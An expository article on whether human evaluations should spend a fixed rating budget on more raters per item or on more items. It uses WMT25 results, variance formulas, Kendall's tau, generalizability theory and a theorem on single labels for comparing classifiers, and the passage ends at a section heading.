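# Annotation efficiency in human evaluation: more raters per item or more items

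## Items, ratings and rankings in human evaluation

Human evaluation means measuring quality by asking people to judge samples. Researchers who build translation software, chatbots or search engines use it to find out which of several models does best and to check their automatic metrics. Each judgement takes a person's time, so an evaluator can pay for only a limited number and has to decide whether to have several people judge the same sample or have each person judge a new one.

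### An ordinary evaluation

The Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) holds a yearly competition in which people score the output of translation systems. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) describes the 2025 edition, and its English–Icelandic contest is typical. Five paid translators from the Árni Magnússon Institute for Icelandic Studies, with between 3 and 25 years of experience, judged nineteen sets of translations. One set came from professional translators, and the organisers ranked it like any other entry. A judge read a segment, usually a paragraph, beside its translation, marked each error as minor or major, and then scored the translation from 0 to 100. The organisers collected two scores for every translated segment, which made 404 for each set of translations and 7,676 in total. At about a minute per score, this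 took some 130 hours for a single language pair.

A system's final score is the plain average of its segment scores, and sorting the averages gives the ranking. The top five were:

| System | Average score | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Human translators | 87.5 | 1 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 77.6 | 2 |
| Erlendur | 68.3 | 3–4 |
| GPT-4.1 | 68.0 | 3–4 |
| Shy-hunyuan-MT | 63.2 | 5 |

Erlendur and GPT-4.1 share a range of ranks because the organisers found no significant difference between them in a Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares two systems segment by segment. The fifth row shows why human scores are useful. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in the organisers' automatic ranking for Icelandic and for nearly every other language pair, but it placed lower in the human ranking. Kocmi and colleagues suggest this may be because its developers had used automatic metrics as a training signal.

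The same arithmetic can be used to rank datasets. To choose between four collections of training text, someone can draw 200 samples from each, have people score them, and sort the collections by average score. Each collection corresponds to a translation system, and each sample to a translated paragraph. The nineteen Icelandic entries all translated the same paragraphs, so a hard paragraph lowered every entry's score. But datasets share no inputs, so one collection can score lower than another because the samples drawn from it happened to be worse.

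### Terms, and majority voting

A *system* is whatever the evaluation ranks by average score, usually a model but sometimes a dataset. An *item* is one unit that raters judge, such as a paragraph together with one system's translation of it. A *rating* is one person's judgement of one item, often called an "annotation" or "label". *N* is the number of distinct items, and *K* is the number of independent ratings per item. The *budget* is the total number of ratings the evaluator can pay for, which equals N × K when every item gets the same number. *Redundancy* means collecting more than one rating per item (K above 1). For each system in the Icelandic contest, K was 2 and N was about 200.

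Measuring the budget in ratings means assuming that every rating costs the same. Zouhar, Kreutzer and colleagues (2026) make this assumption explicitly in *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking*, and they also assume that the cost of generating outputs is negligible compared with the cost of judging them. This seems reasonable for translation, since a second rater has to read the whole paragraph just as the first did. It would be less reasonable where the inputs themselves are expensive, such as questions that specialists have to write.

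When ratings are numbers, the K ratings of an item combine by averaging. When they are categories, such as "toxic" and "not toxic", evaluators usually combine them by *majority voting*: the label that most raters chose becomes the item's label, and the minority's votes drop out. (With three or more categories the winning label may have less than half the votes, and the precise name is plurality voting.)

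Voting can make labels more accurate. If each rater independently gives the right label 80% of the time, the majority of three raters is right 89.6% of the time, and the majority of five 94.2%. Two raters are no better than one. They are both right 64% of the time and split 32% of the time, so if a coin toss settles the splits, they are right 80% of the time overall. Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008) note in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?* that when ties are broken at random, any even number of voters does exactly as well as the odd number below it.

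All of this assumes that a correct label exists. When raters disagree because they see the matter differently, voting discards information. *Building better AI benchmarks* (Korn and Welty, 2026) gives the example of toxicity ratings, where two comments can end up with the same winning label although raters were nearly split on one and much closer to agreement on the other.

### Comparing two rankings: Kendall's tau

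To judge whether a cheaper design is good enough, researchers compare the ranking it yields with another one, which may come from a repeat of the evaluation or from a much larger set of ratings that stands in for the truth. The usual measure of agreement is *Kendall's tau*. It looks at every pair of systems and checks whether the two rankings put the pair in the same order:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

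Suppose somebody repeats the evaluation of the first four systems in the Icelandic table with new paragraphs and finds GPT-4.1 ahead of Erlendur, which would be unsurprising because only 0.3 points separated them. Four systems make six pairs. Five pairs keep their order, since human translators still beat Gemini, Erlendur and GPT-4.1, and Gemini still beats Erlendur and GPT-4.1. Only the pair of Erlendur and GPT-4.1 flips, so Kendall's τ = (5 − 1)/6 = 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, exactly reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average.

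If there are no ties, the share of pairs that have swapped order is (1 − τ)/2, which is often easier to interpret than τ itself. *LLM-based relevance assessment still can't replace human relevance assessment* (2024), a study of search systems, interprets a τ of 0.84 this way, as about 8% of system pairs swapped, or roughly 140 pairs among the 60 systems compared. The value of τ also depends on which systems are included. In the same study, it was 0.89 with all 75 systems and fell to 0.84 without the bottom 15. Very weak systems are easy to place, so pairs that contain one tend to be ordered correctly. Including them therefore raises τ even though the evaluation is no better at separating the good systems.

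Plain tau also counts every swap equally, wherever it occurs in the ranking. An evaluator who mainly wants to know the winner may prefer a *weighted Kendall's tau*, in which some pairs count for more. In their main experiments, Zouhar and colleagues weight each system by one over the square of its rank, and each pair by the product of its two systems' weights. For the four Icelandic systems, swapping third and fourth place gives a weighted tau of 0.97, while swapping first and second gives −0.05. Plain tau is 0.67 in both cases. The choice of measure can therefore change which of two designs does better, even on identical ratings.

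### Six hundred ratings

An evaluator who can pay for 600 ratings per system could have 600 items rated once or 200 items rated three times. Korn and Welty compare this choice to judging a restaurant by having either 1,000 people each try one meal or 20 people all try the same 50 meals.

Collecting several ratings per item helps because raters err and differ, even when they are professionals. Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, collected nearly 140,000 ratings of translated segments from professional translators and found that raters often had quite different distributions of scores, sometimes on the same items. From reading the data, they suspect that most of this difference is due to harshness or leniency, since one rater marks as minor an error that another marks as major. If an item's only rating comes from an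 unusually harsh rater, its score is too low and the error can't be detected from the data. Second and third ratings move the score towards what raters in general would give.

New items are worth paying for because re-rating the same items cannot correct an unlucky sample. In the WMT25 contest for English–Estonian, the top score was 96.8 on literary texts and 71.0 on transcribed speech. If a system handles messy transcripts better than its rivals do, but the 200 chosen items happen to include few transcripts, that system will rank too low however many raters score each item. Another 400 items would probably correct the imbalance.

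Riley and colleagues report figures that illustrate the two kinds of error. They took pairs of raters who had judged the same documents and computed Kendall's tau between the two raters' rankings of the systems. For English–Chinese, tau averaged only 0.29 when the rankings were based on a single document, but was 0.85 when they were based on all the documents the two raters had in common, so much of the disagreement on single documents averaged out. For English–German, the two figures were 0.40 and 0.69. More of the disagreement remained, although the English–German raters had fewer documents in common, which may account for part of the gap.

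At a fixed budget, each extra rating per item means proportionally fewer items, so the evaluator cannot reduce the error from rater variation without increasing the error from item sampling. According to Riley and colleagues, the better choice depends on which source of noise is greater, which one can estimate and put into a formula.

### Three different goals

The answer also depends on what the evaluator wants to know, and advice that suits one purpose can be poor advice for another.

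The most common purpose of human evaluation is *ordering systems*, for which only the differences between systems matter. A rater who takes ten points off everything doesn't change the order, provided that they rate every system equally often. An evaluator may want to know only the best system, the order of the top three, or the order of the whole list.

*Estimating one system's score* requires more than ranking several. A company that will release a translation system only if it averages 80 has to worry about which items it chose and about the harsh rater, whose ten-point deduction now counts in full. The WMT25 organisers deliberately picked difficult documents where they had enough to choose from, then kept the half of the test set on which the systems' translations differed most, because segments that all systems translate alike add little to a ranking. This is sensible for a competition,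 but Gemini's 77.6 in Icelandic therefore measures its performance on selected texts, and doesn't estimate how it does on ordinary ones. Riley and colleagues say that their recommendations concern ranking, not absolute quality. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) measures how much a labour-saving method improves the estimate of an average human score, then separately tests, on 19 question-answering systems, whether the gain carries over to their ranking.

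The remaining goal is *describing how people disagree* about an item. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, consider subjective judgements, such as whether a tweet is offensive. They hold that these judgements have no single right answer and that the truth about an item is a distribution of answers. They therefore treat a dataset as a matrix of N items by K responses and object to the usual practice of collapsing each row into one number. For this purpose, a single rating per item is useless however many items there are, because one answer cannot show a spread. By contrast, DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that people rated for safety, has 123 raters and only 350 conversations.

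The choice between more items and more raters can also depend on how models are ranked. Korn and Welty report that ranking models by how well they match the majority's label generally favours more items, while ranking them by how closely their answers reproduce the whole range of human answers generally favours more raters per item.

### The habit of three to five

Many evaluators collect three to five ratings per item without working any of this out. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) trace that number to a 2008 study by Snow and colleagues, and point out that it comes from research on machine learning rather than on how to evaluate machine learning systems.

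Snow and colleagues tested whether cheap, untrained workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, could replace experts in labelling data. They bought ten labels per item on five language tasks. In one task, workers scored 100 news headlines for six emotions and for how positive or negative they were overall. The researchers averaged the scores of one to ten workers and measured how well each average correlated with expert judgements. On average, it took four workers to match one expert, but the number varied by emotion. Two workers were enough for anger, disgust and sadness, while surprise needed nine and even ten were not enough for fear. The 7,000 labels for this task cost two dollars. The researchers also trained a classifier on workers' labels and found that these could be as effective as expert labels.

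Snow and colleagues estimated that it takes four untrained workers to match one expert on a given headline. They did not ask whether the money would have been better spent on new headlines, and their experts would have been the natural choice of rater in a contest like WMT's. The value of repeated labels was disputed even for training data. Homan and colleagues cite 2014 work by Lin and others, which holds that labeling more items once each is more valuable than collecting several labels per item.

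Researchers who have since studied how many ratings per item an evaluation needs have recommended either fewer or more than is customary. Riley and colleagues recommend one rating per item for ranking translation systems, while Korn and Welty conclude that it often takes more than ten ratings per item for results to reflect the range of human opinion.

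## How items and raters contribute to error in a ranking

A short calculation shows why Riley and colleagues prefer one rating per item and why other evaluators might reasonably collect more. It first splits a rating into parts that vary for different reasons.

### The parts of a rating

Suppose that several systems respond to the same inputs, as the translation systems in the Icelandic contest did. The usual model writes each rating as a sum:

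rating = system quality + input difficulty + system-by-item interaction + rater noise

System quality is the average score a system would get over every possible input and rater, and a perfect ranking would sort systems by it. Input difficulty is the amount by which an input shifts every system's score, as when a garbled transcript lowers scores by fifteen points. The interaction is the effect specific to one system on one input. If one system loses only five points on that transcript, its ten-point advantage is interaction. Rater noise is everything that would change if a different person scored the same output, including harshness and inattention.

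Difficulty, interaction and noise each have a mean of zero, and the model treats them as independent. Variance, the average squared distance from zero, measures the typical size of each. D is the variance of difficulty, I of the interaction and E of the noise.

With N items and K ratings on each, the error in one system's average score has the variance

(D + I + E/K) / N

Adding items shrinks all three parts, while adding ratings to the same items shrinks only the noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the equivalent formula for language models answering test questions, where K is the number of times a model answers each question. Miller points out that once the noise term E/K is far smaller than the rest, raising K further has little effect.

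### Why difficulty cancels

A ranking depends only on differences between systems. Take system A's rating on an input and subtract system B's rating on the same input. The difficulty appears in both, so it drops out, leaving the gap in quality, two interaction terms and two lots of noise. Averaged over N shared inputs, the difference between the systems has the variance

2 × (I + E/K) / N

If the evaluator can afford B ratings per system, then N = B/K, and the formula becomes

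2 × (K × I + E) / B

The noise contributes 2E/B however the evaluator spreads the ratings, because the average always includes B separate errors. The interaction's contribution grows in proportion to K, because every repeated rating takes the place of a new item. The variance is therefore smallest at K = 1 unless the interaction is zero.

Take an interaction variance of 1, a noise variance of 4, a true gap of 0.3 and 600 ratings per system. With one rating per item, the variance of the difference is 2 × 5/600 = 0.0167, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.129. The true gap is 2.32 times as large. Averages over hundreds of items follow a nearly normal (bell-shaped) distribution, so the better system comes out ahead with the probability that a normal variable stays below 2.32 standard deviations, which is 99.0%. The same steps for other values of K give:

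| Ratings per item (K) | Items per system (N) | Standard deviation of the difference | Chance of the correct order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 0.129 | 99.0% |
| 2 | 300 | 0.141 | 98.3% |
| 3 | 200 | 0.153 | 97.5% |
| 5 | 120 | 0.173 | 95.8% |
| 10 | 60 | 0.216 | 91.8% |

For the same total number of ratings, going from one rating per item to three lowers the chance of ranking the systems correctly from 99.0% to 97.5%, so the order is wrong two and a half times as often. With three ratings per item, an evaluator would need 840 ratings per system, 40% more, to get back to 99.0%.

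Rating each item several times reduces the accuracy of the ranking more when the systems don't share inputs, as with datasets. The difficulty variance D then stays in the formula and is multiplied by K, as the interaction is. If D is 5 and everything else is as before, the chance of the correct order is 95.0% with one rating per item and 86.6% with three.

All of this assumes that the evaluator can get more items. If only 200 shared inputs exist, rating each output once gives the correct order 91.0% of the time, and rating it three times gives 97.5%. Further ratings could not raise this above 99.9%, because the interaction on those 200 inputs would remain.

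The variance added by using more raters per item at a fixed budget also depends on the ratio of noise to interaction, which is 4 to 1 in the example. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of language models on shared questions and typically found more variation from rerunning the models than from the choice of questions. On a set of 500 mathematics problems, the error from the choice of questions was usually less than half the error from rerunning, so the ratio of variances was above 4 to 1. For two models trained from the same starting point and tested on software tasks, it was about 36 to 1. At that ratio, going from one repetition to three at a fixed budget raises the variance of the difference by only 5%, compared with 40% in the example. These figures measure variation in models' answers, so they can't replace a measurement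 of how human raters vary. They do suggest that closely related systems have small interactions, and that K then matters less.

### Distinct items, shared inputs

Zouhar and colleagues prove two general results of this kind. Their model is simpler, with only quality, difficulty and independent noise.

One lemma is that a single system's average score has the smallest variance when every rating is of a different item. The variance of an average depends on the variance of each rating and the covariance of each pair of ratings, meaning how far the two tend to move together. Ratings of different items are independent, so their covariance is zero. Two ratings of the same item share its difficulty, so their covariance is D, which is positive. Any repetition therefore adds to the variance.

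Their other lemma states that, when the number of ratings for each system is fixed, the variance of the difference between two systems is smallest when their sets of inputs overlap as much as possible. Shared inputs move both averages in the same direction, and this common movement cancels in the subtraction. If one system has 600 ratings and the other 300, the 300 inputs should all be among the 600. With a difficulty variance of 5 and a noise variance of 5, full overlap gives a variance of 0.033, against 0.050 with no overlap.

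Together, the lemmas justify a simple procedure. The evaluator puts the inputs in one fixed order, and whenever a system is due another rating, uses the first input on the list that the system hasn't been rated on. The only decision left is which system to rate next, and the adaptive rules covered later address this.

The lemma on distinct items is weaker support for K = 1 in a ranking than it may seem, because it concerns the accuracy of one system's average, and item difficulty cancels when systems are ranked on shared inputs. If systems and items don't interact, as in Zouhar and colleagues' model, the variance of the difference is 2E/B whatever the value of K, so 200 items with three ratings each would order the systems as well as 600 items with one. The case against redundancy in such a ranking therefore depends on the interaction between systems and items. Wang measured this interaction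 as question-related error on shared questions, so it does occur between language models, though it is often small.

### From pairs to Kendall's tau

The probability of ordering one pair correctly also gives the expected agreement between the whole ranking and the true one. Since Kendall's tau counts a correctly ordered pair as 1 and a reversed pair as −1, a pair with probability P of the correct order contributes P − (1 − P) = 2P − 1 on average. Hence

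expected τ = the average of 2P − 1 over all pairs

The pairs aren't independent, since one lucky system can win several of them, but this doesn't affect the expected tau because the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. Urbano and Marrero (2016) derive this result for search engines in *Toward Estimating the Rank Correlation*. For a weighted tau, the average over pairs is weighted too.

Suppose four systems have true scores spaced 0.1 apart, with the same variances and budget as in the earlier example. Three pairs of systems then differ by 0.1, two by 0.2 and one by 0.3.

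| True gap | Number of pairs | P with K = 1 | P with K = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 3 | 78.1% | 74.4% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 93.9% | 90.5% |
| 0.3 | 1 | 99.0% | 97.5% |
| Expected τ | | 0.74 | 0.67 |

Most of the difference in τ comes from the three closest pairs. If the gaps were ten times as wide, both designs would have an expected τ of nearly 1, and an experiment comparing them would show almost no difference.

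Real evaluators don't know the true gaps and have to estimate each P from the data. Urbano and Marrero tested several ways of doing this on 30,000 simulated evaluations modelled on three past competitions between search engines. Their estimates of τ were off by about 0.035 on average with 50 search topics and by about 0.065 with ten. The estimates tended to be too high, especially with few topics. This is probably partly because noise spreads the observed averages further apart than the true ones, which makes the ranking look more secure than it is.

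### When preparing an item costs money

So far, every rating has cost the same. That assumption fails when somebody has to write and check new inputs or pay for long generations. Suppose that preparing an item costs as much as c ratings. Then each item with K ratings costs c + K, the budget buys N = B/(c + K) items, and the variance of the difference between two systems is

2 × (I + E/K) × (c + K) / B

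Multiplying out the brackets gives four terms: c × I, E, K × I and c × E/K. K doesn't affect the first two. K × I grows with K while c × E/K shrinks, and their sum is smallest where they are equal, at K² = c × E/I. Hence

best K = √( item cost / rating cost × noise variance / interaction variance )

In the example, the noise variance is four times the interaction variance. If an item costs as much as four ratings, the best number of ratings per item is K = √(4 × 4) = 4. For the price of 600 ratings, one can then have either 120 items with one rating each or 75 items with four ratings each. With a true gap of 0.3, the 120 items give the correct order 85.1% of the time and the 75 items 90.3%.

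Choosing a K slightly above or below the best value raises the variance only a little. Three or five ratings per item keep it within about 2% of the minimum, while two or eight raise it by 12.5% and a single rating raises it by 56%. Because K has to be a whole number, a single rating is still the best choice as long as c × E/I is below 2. In the example, this holds when preparing an item costs less than half as much as a rating.

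The relevant cost is the cost per item, and each input supplies one item for every system compared. In a contest with nineteen entries, one new paragraph supplies nineteen items, so even a paragraph that cost as much as 76 ratings would add only the cost of four ratings to each item. Large contests therefore have less reason to repeat ratings than comparisons of two or three systems on the same expensive inputs.

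Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, apply the same formula to programming tests, where the repetitions are new attempts by a model. They ran 16 models five times on each of 99 problems, under two different prompts. In their data, five runs per problem would be the best choice if a new problem cost as much as about 88 runs. Here too, the error changes little near the optimum. If problems cost ten times more than that, keeping five runs would widen the error margin by only 1.3%, and if they cost a tenth as much, by 9%.

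However, Zhou and colleagues estimate one model's score, so the variance in their denominator includes difficulty as well as interaction. When systems are ranked on shared inputs, difficulty cancels, so the denominator is smaller and the best K is larger. An evaluator who took the ratio from a study of single scores would collect too few repetitions for a ranking.

To use the formula, an evaluator needs separate estimates of I and E, which single ratings cannot provide. If an item's only rating is unusually low, the evaluator cannot tell whether the system handled the input badly or the rater was careless. A pilot study therefore needs at least two ratings on some items. Zhou and colleagues found that two or three runs on half of their problems were enough for a rough estimate. An evaluator who has already settled on K = 1 can skip this step, because the number of items needed then depends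 only on the sum I + E, which can be estimated from single ratings.

The formula assumes that every item has the same K and that scores are numerical. A later section covers collecting extra ratings only for uncertain items. For binary labels, such as "correct" and "incorrect", the theorem in the next section gives the comparison directly.

### Planning with generalizability theory

Psychologists developed this planning method for exams and tests. Brennan's (1992) teaching module, *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, describes *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972), by Lee Cronbach and colleagues, as the first comprehensive account of what they called *generalizability theory*. The older theory of tests combined all error into one term, while generalizability theory gives each source of error its own variance, so a planner can work out how much adding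 questions or raters would reduce error.

The researcher first runs a *G study* (for generalizability), collecting a modest set of ratings, ideally with every rater scoring every answer, to estimate each variance. They then run a *D study* (for decision), dividing those variances by the numbers of questions and raters in a proposed design to predict its error before paying for it.

Brennan's invented example is an essay exam in which the people taking it correspond to systems and the essay questions to inputs. The variance of the interaction between people and questions is 0.15, that between people and raters is 0.04, and the remaining noise is 0.12. With three questions and two raters who each mark every essay, the error that affects the ranking of people is

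0.15/3 + 0.04/2 + 0.12/6 = 0.09

With six questions it falls to 0.055. The middle term, 0.04/2 = 0.02, is the same in both designs because it depends only on the number of raters.

Brennan also distinguishes *relative error*, which affects comparisons between people, from *absolute error*, which affects how close a person's score is to the right value. Absolute error includes everything in relative error plus differences in question difficulty and rater harshness. In the design with three questions and two raters, relative error is 0.09 and absolute error is 0.12. In system evaluation, relative error applies to ranking systems and absolute error to estimating one system's score.

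Researchers soon combined these predictions with budgets. *Alternative Solutions For Optimization Problems In Generalizability Theory* (Sanders, 1991) works through an exam with a budget of 3,000 dollars. Each question costs 40 dollars, each rater costs 80 dollars, and having one rater mark one question costs another 80 dollars. The best whole-number design has seven questions and four raters. If marking costs nothing, the best design for the same budget has about 40 questions and 17 or 18 raters. Sanders notes that the mathematics is essentially the same as in survey sampling, where statisticians have long had to choose how many towns to visit and how many households to interview in each.

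Search-engine researchers have also adopted the method. *Test theory for evaluating reliability of IR test collections* describes how to predict a test's reliability from its number of queries and assessors before it is built.

*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) uses a pilot of 30 questions from MMLU, a large multiple-choice exam for language models, to decide how to allocate a fixed number of model calls. The resulting plan used calls on new questions first, then on variations in prompt wording once the remaining 170 questions ran out. Asking every question three times instead gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as the plan at every number of calls tested. This agrees with the variance formula, but the test measured how accurately each design estimated a score, not how well it ranked models.

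### Lasting differences between raters

The model at the start of this section treats all rater effects as noise, as if each rating came from a new person. In practice a handful of raters produce all the ratings, and each brings the same habits to every item.

One such habit is leniency. If a harsh rater scores system A's translation of a paragraph and a mild one scores system B's, the difference in their standards becomes part of the measured difference between the systems. If the same person scores every system's translation of that paragraph, the harshness affects all the scores equally and cancels, just as difficulty does. Riley and colleagues call this arrangement *pseudo-side-by-side*: raters see one output at a time, but each rater gets all the systems' outputs for an input. They contrast it with giving each rater the same number of outputs from every system, which would cancel a constant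 harshness but not harshness that depends on the input, such as a rater's strict views about style in one particular field. A later section covers their experiments on how much the grouping helps. Grouping also affects the best K, because removing leniency from the comparison lowers E, which leaves less for repeated ratings to average out.

Grouping cannot cancel a rater's lasting preference for one system over another. Some raters like long answers, for example, and favour whichever system writes them. Let T be the variance of these preferences and R the number of raters, who share the work equally. The variance of the difference between two systems becomes

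2 × [ T/R + (I + E/K) / N ]

More items shrink the second part but leave T/R unchanged, so even a small T can be a problem. In the 600-rating example, suppose T is 0.05, one eightieth of the noise variance. With one rating per item, three raters would order the pair correctly 91.0% of the time, and thirty raters 98.3% of the time. Even with unlimited items, three raters would reach only 95.0%, below the 99.0% that 600 ratings achieve when raters have no such preferences.

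In *Two Emojis of Difference*, Sadab and Sakhawat (2026) found severe disagreement between raters in their own benchmark. Eight language models summarised the emotion of 290 Bangla sentences in one to five emojis. Three fluent speakers rated every summary, giving 6,960 ratings, so neither rater leniency nor sentence difficulty could distort the ranking. The raters' rankings still barely agreed, and Kendall's tau between pairs of raters was −0.36, 0.07 and 0.00. Removing one rater changed the winner in two cases out of three, and one model ranked anywhere from first to last depending on who was left out.

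Much of the disagreement between raters came from how much they valued additional emojis. One rater gave about a third of a point more for each additional emoji, while another showed no significant preference for more. The models averaged between 2.6 and 4.9 emojis per summary, so the first rater's preference could easily outweigh the 0.34-point gap between the best and worst models' average scores.

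The conventional analysis, which compares the systems sentence by sentence, found significant differences between 19 of the 28 pairs of systems. When Sadab and Sakhawat treated the three raters as a sample of possible raters, they found no significant differences. They estimated that it would take 27 raters for the 290 sentences to reach the customary reliability coefficient of 0.8, on a scale from 0 to 1, and that three raters would not reach it with any number of sentences. Even 27 is probably too low, because the raters' disagreements about the systems were larger than the differences between the systems' averages, and in that situation the standard method estimates the true differences between systems as zero.

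Whether T counts as error depends on whose judgement the ranking is meant to represent. If a company cares only about the opinions of its own three editors, their preferences are part of what it wants to measure. Generalizability theory calls such raters *fixed*, and those who stand in for a wider population *random*. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on using language models as raters, likewise says that if a researcher is interested only in one specific set of models, those models' lasting disagreements about the order of the responses no longer count as error. For a public ranking of chatbots or translation systems, the raters are nearly always a sample of a larger group.

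Having too few raters is a different problem from having too few ratings per item, though the two are easily confused. Suppose that six raters can give 600 ratings per system in total, with the same variances as before. If all six score the same 100 items (K = 6), they order the pair correctly 91.0% of the time. If they divide 600 items among themselves (K = 1), they do so 95.0% of the time. T/R is the same in both designs, but the second covers six times as many items. To reduce T/R, the evaluator has to hire more raters, and can still collect only one rating per item.

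## A theorem on single labels for comparing two classifiers

The variance formula applies to averaged numerical scores. In many test sets, each input is instead labeled by majority vote, and a classifier scores a point when its answer matches the label. Dorner and Hardt (2024) study this case for two categories and two classifiers in *Don't Label Twice*. They prove that, with a large enough budget, collecting one label on each of many inputs identifies the better classifier more often than taking a majority vote on each of fewer inputs.

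This result goes against common practice. Dorner and Hardt list well-known test sets for sentiment, toxicity and medical images whose labels come from votes. They also note that researchers often collect more labels per input for testing than for training.

### The setting

In this section, an item is an input. Raters label it without seeing the classifiers' answers, and the same label is used to grade every classifier. Each item has one correct label out of two. The worse classifier gives the correct label with probability p and the better one with probability p + ε, where ε is the margin between them. A rater gives it with probability q > 1/2. The evaluator has B labels, collects K of them on each of N = B/K random items, takes the majority vote on each item, and picks the classifier that matches more of the majority labels. K is odd, because an even number of voters does no better than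 the odd number below it.

The evaluator chooses the items without knowing the classifiers' answers. An evaluator who knew the answers could label only the items on which the two classifiers disagree, but a public test set has to work for classifiers that don't exist yet.

Dorner and Hardt describe each item by a *gap indicator*, G. It is +1 if only the better classifier matches the label, −1 if only the worse one does, and 0 if both give the same answer. The evaluator picks correctly when the sum of G over all items is positive. If the raters and the two classifiers all err independently, then

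P(G = +1) = qε + p(1 − p − ε)

P(G = −1) = (1 − q)ε + p(1 − p − ε)

and G is 0 the rest of the time. The shared term, p(1 − p − ε), is the probability that the worse classifier is right and the better one wrong. The opposite case is more likely by exactly ε. A correct label gives the point to whichever classifier is right, and a wrong label gives it to the other.

The average of G is the difference between the two probabilities, (2q − 1)ε. Wrong labels therefore shrink the measured gap between the classifiers. If raters are right 80% of the time, a true margin of 1 percentage point is measured as 0.6 points on average. In the earlier model, repeated ratings reduced the noise around a gap of fixed size. Here, voting makes the labels more accurate, which widens the measured gap. The question is whether this makes up for having fewer items.

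### 1,500 labels

As an example, suppose two classifiers are right 80% and 81% of the time, raters are right 80% of the time, and there are 1,500 labels. With one label per item, G is +1 with probability 0.160 and −1 with probability 0.154. The classifiers agree on the remaining 68.6% of items, so those labels have no effect on the comparison.

Over 1,500 items the better classifier leads by 1,500 × 0.006 = 9 points on average. The variance of G is about 0.314, so the standard deviation of the lead is √(1,500 × 0.314) = 21.7. The average lead is 0.41 standard deviations above zero, and a normal variable stays above zero 66% of the time in that case. For three and five labels per item, the same steps give:

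| Labels per item (K) | Items (N) | Accuracy of the voted label | Measured gap | Chance of picking the better classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 80.0% | 0.60 points | 66% |
| 3 | 500 | 89.6% | 0.79 points | 62% |
| 5 | 300 | 94.2% | 0.88 points | 61% |

The approximation splits ties evenly between the classifiers. Dorner and Hardt count a tie as a failure, which lowers the first figure by about one point and the second by about one and a half.

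With three labels per item, an evaluator would need about 2,580 labels, 72% more, to get back to a 66% chance. The loss comes from having fewer items, not from ignoring minority votes. If the evaluator scored each classifier by the share of the three raters who agreed with it, instead of by whether it matched the majority, the chance would still be 62%.

None of these designs is reliable. With one label per item, picking the better classifier 95% of the time would require about 23,600 labels, because a margin of one point is small compared with the 31.4% of items on which the classifiers differ.

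### The square-root test

Three voters get the right answer if all three are right or exactly two are, which happens with probability

q³ + 3q²(1 − q) = 3q² − 2q³

Putting this in place of q in the measured gap and dividing by the gap for a single label gives the factor by which voting widens the gap:

1 + 2q(1 − q)

At q = 0.8 the factor is 1.32. It is largest when raters are barely better than chance, where it approaches 1.5.

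To find out whether this is enough, Dorner and Hardt first use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far an average of independent values can stray from its expected value. For N values between −1 and 1 with a positive mean g, the probability that their sum fails to be positive is at most exp(−N × g²/2). With one label per item, N is K times as large. With K labels per item, g is larger. Voting gives the better guarantee only if it multiplies g by more than √K, and it never does:

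| Labels per item (K) | Factor voting needs (√K) | Factor when raters are near chance | Factor when q = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.73 | 1.50 | 1.32 |
| 5 | 2.24 | 1.88 | 1.47 |
| 9 | 3.00 | 2.46 | 1.60 |

When raters are barely better than chance, the factor approaches about 80% of √K as K grows. With more accurate raters, it is a smaller fraction of √K because voting has fewer errors to correct. Dorner and Hardt prove that the factor stays below √K for every K and every q above one half.

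### From a bound to a proof

The square-root test compares guaranteed limits on how often each test set fails, and these can be far from the actual failure rates. In the case with 1,500 labels, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees a failure rate of at most 97.3% for a single-label test set and 98.4% for one with three labels per item, but the actual rates are about 34% and 38%. The single-label design's better guarantee is not enough to show that it is the better design, because the inequality might be looser for one design than for the other. Hoeffding's inequality uses only the mean and range of G and ignores that G is usually zero.

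*Cramér's theorem*, from the branch of probability that studies very unlikely outcomes, supplies what is missing: the exact rate at which the probability of failure shrinks as items accumulate. If G is +1, −1 and 0 with probabilities x, y and z, the probability of failure shrinks in the long run like

(2√(xy) + z)^N

When x and y are equal, the expression in brackets is x + y + z = 1, and more items don't help. The further apart x and y are, the smaller the expression is and the faster the probability of failure falls as items are added. In the case above, that probability eventually halves with every 12,100 additional labels if each item gets one label, and with every 20,800 if each gets three.

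The remaining step is to show that single labels have the faster rate whatever the accuracies. Dorner and Hardt start from q = 0.5, where labels are random, so neither design gives any information and the difference between the two rates is zero. They then show that this difference grows steadily as q rises towards 1, so it is positive for every q above 0.5. The design with the faster rate must have the lower probability of failure once the budget is large enough, which proves the theorem.

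The full version of the theorem also allows the classifiers to fail on the same items and the labels to be less accurate on some items than on others, subject to two conditions on how the errors are related.

### Smaller budgets

The theorem guarantees that single labels are better than multiple labels per item once the budget is large enough, but it gives no general formula for how large. In one example, where the classifiers are right 70% and 80% of the time and raters are right 75% of the time, the decay rates are enough to show that single labels beat three labels per item from a budget of about 1,800 labels. If the classifiers were closer in accuracy, the budget would have to be far larger.

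For smaller budgets, the evidence is numerical. Dorner and Hardt computed the probability of a correct pick for almost five billion settings, varying two label accuracies and three classifier accuracies from 0.50 to 0.99 in steps of 0.01. They compared single labels with three and eleven labels per item, and tested the repeated-label designs with 1 to 11, 100, 101, 1,000 and 1,001 items. Whenever the conditions held, single labels did at least as well, except where both probabilities were so close to 1 that they differed by about one in a trillion, which they attribute to floating-point rounding. They conjecture that single labels are better at every budget. The search supports this at only a few budgets in the hundreds of labels, because it skipped 12 to 99 and 102 to 999 items.

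### More than two classifiers

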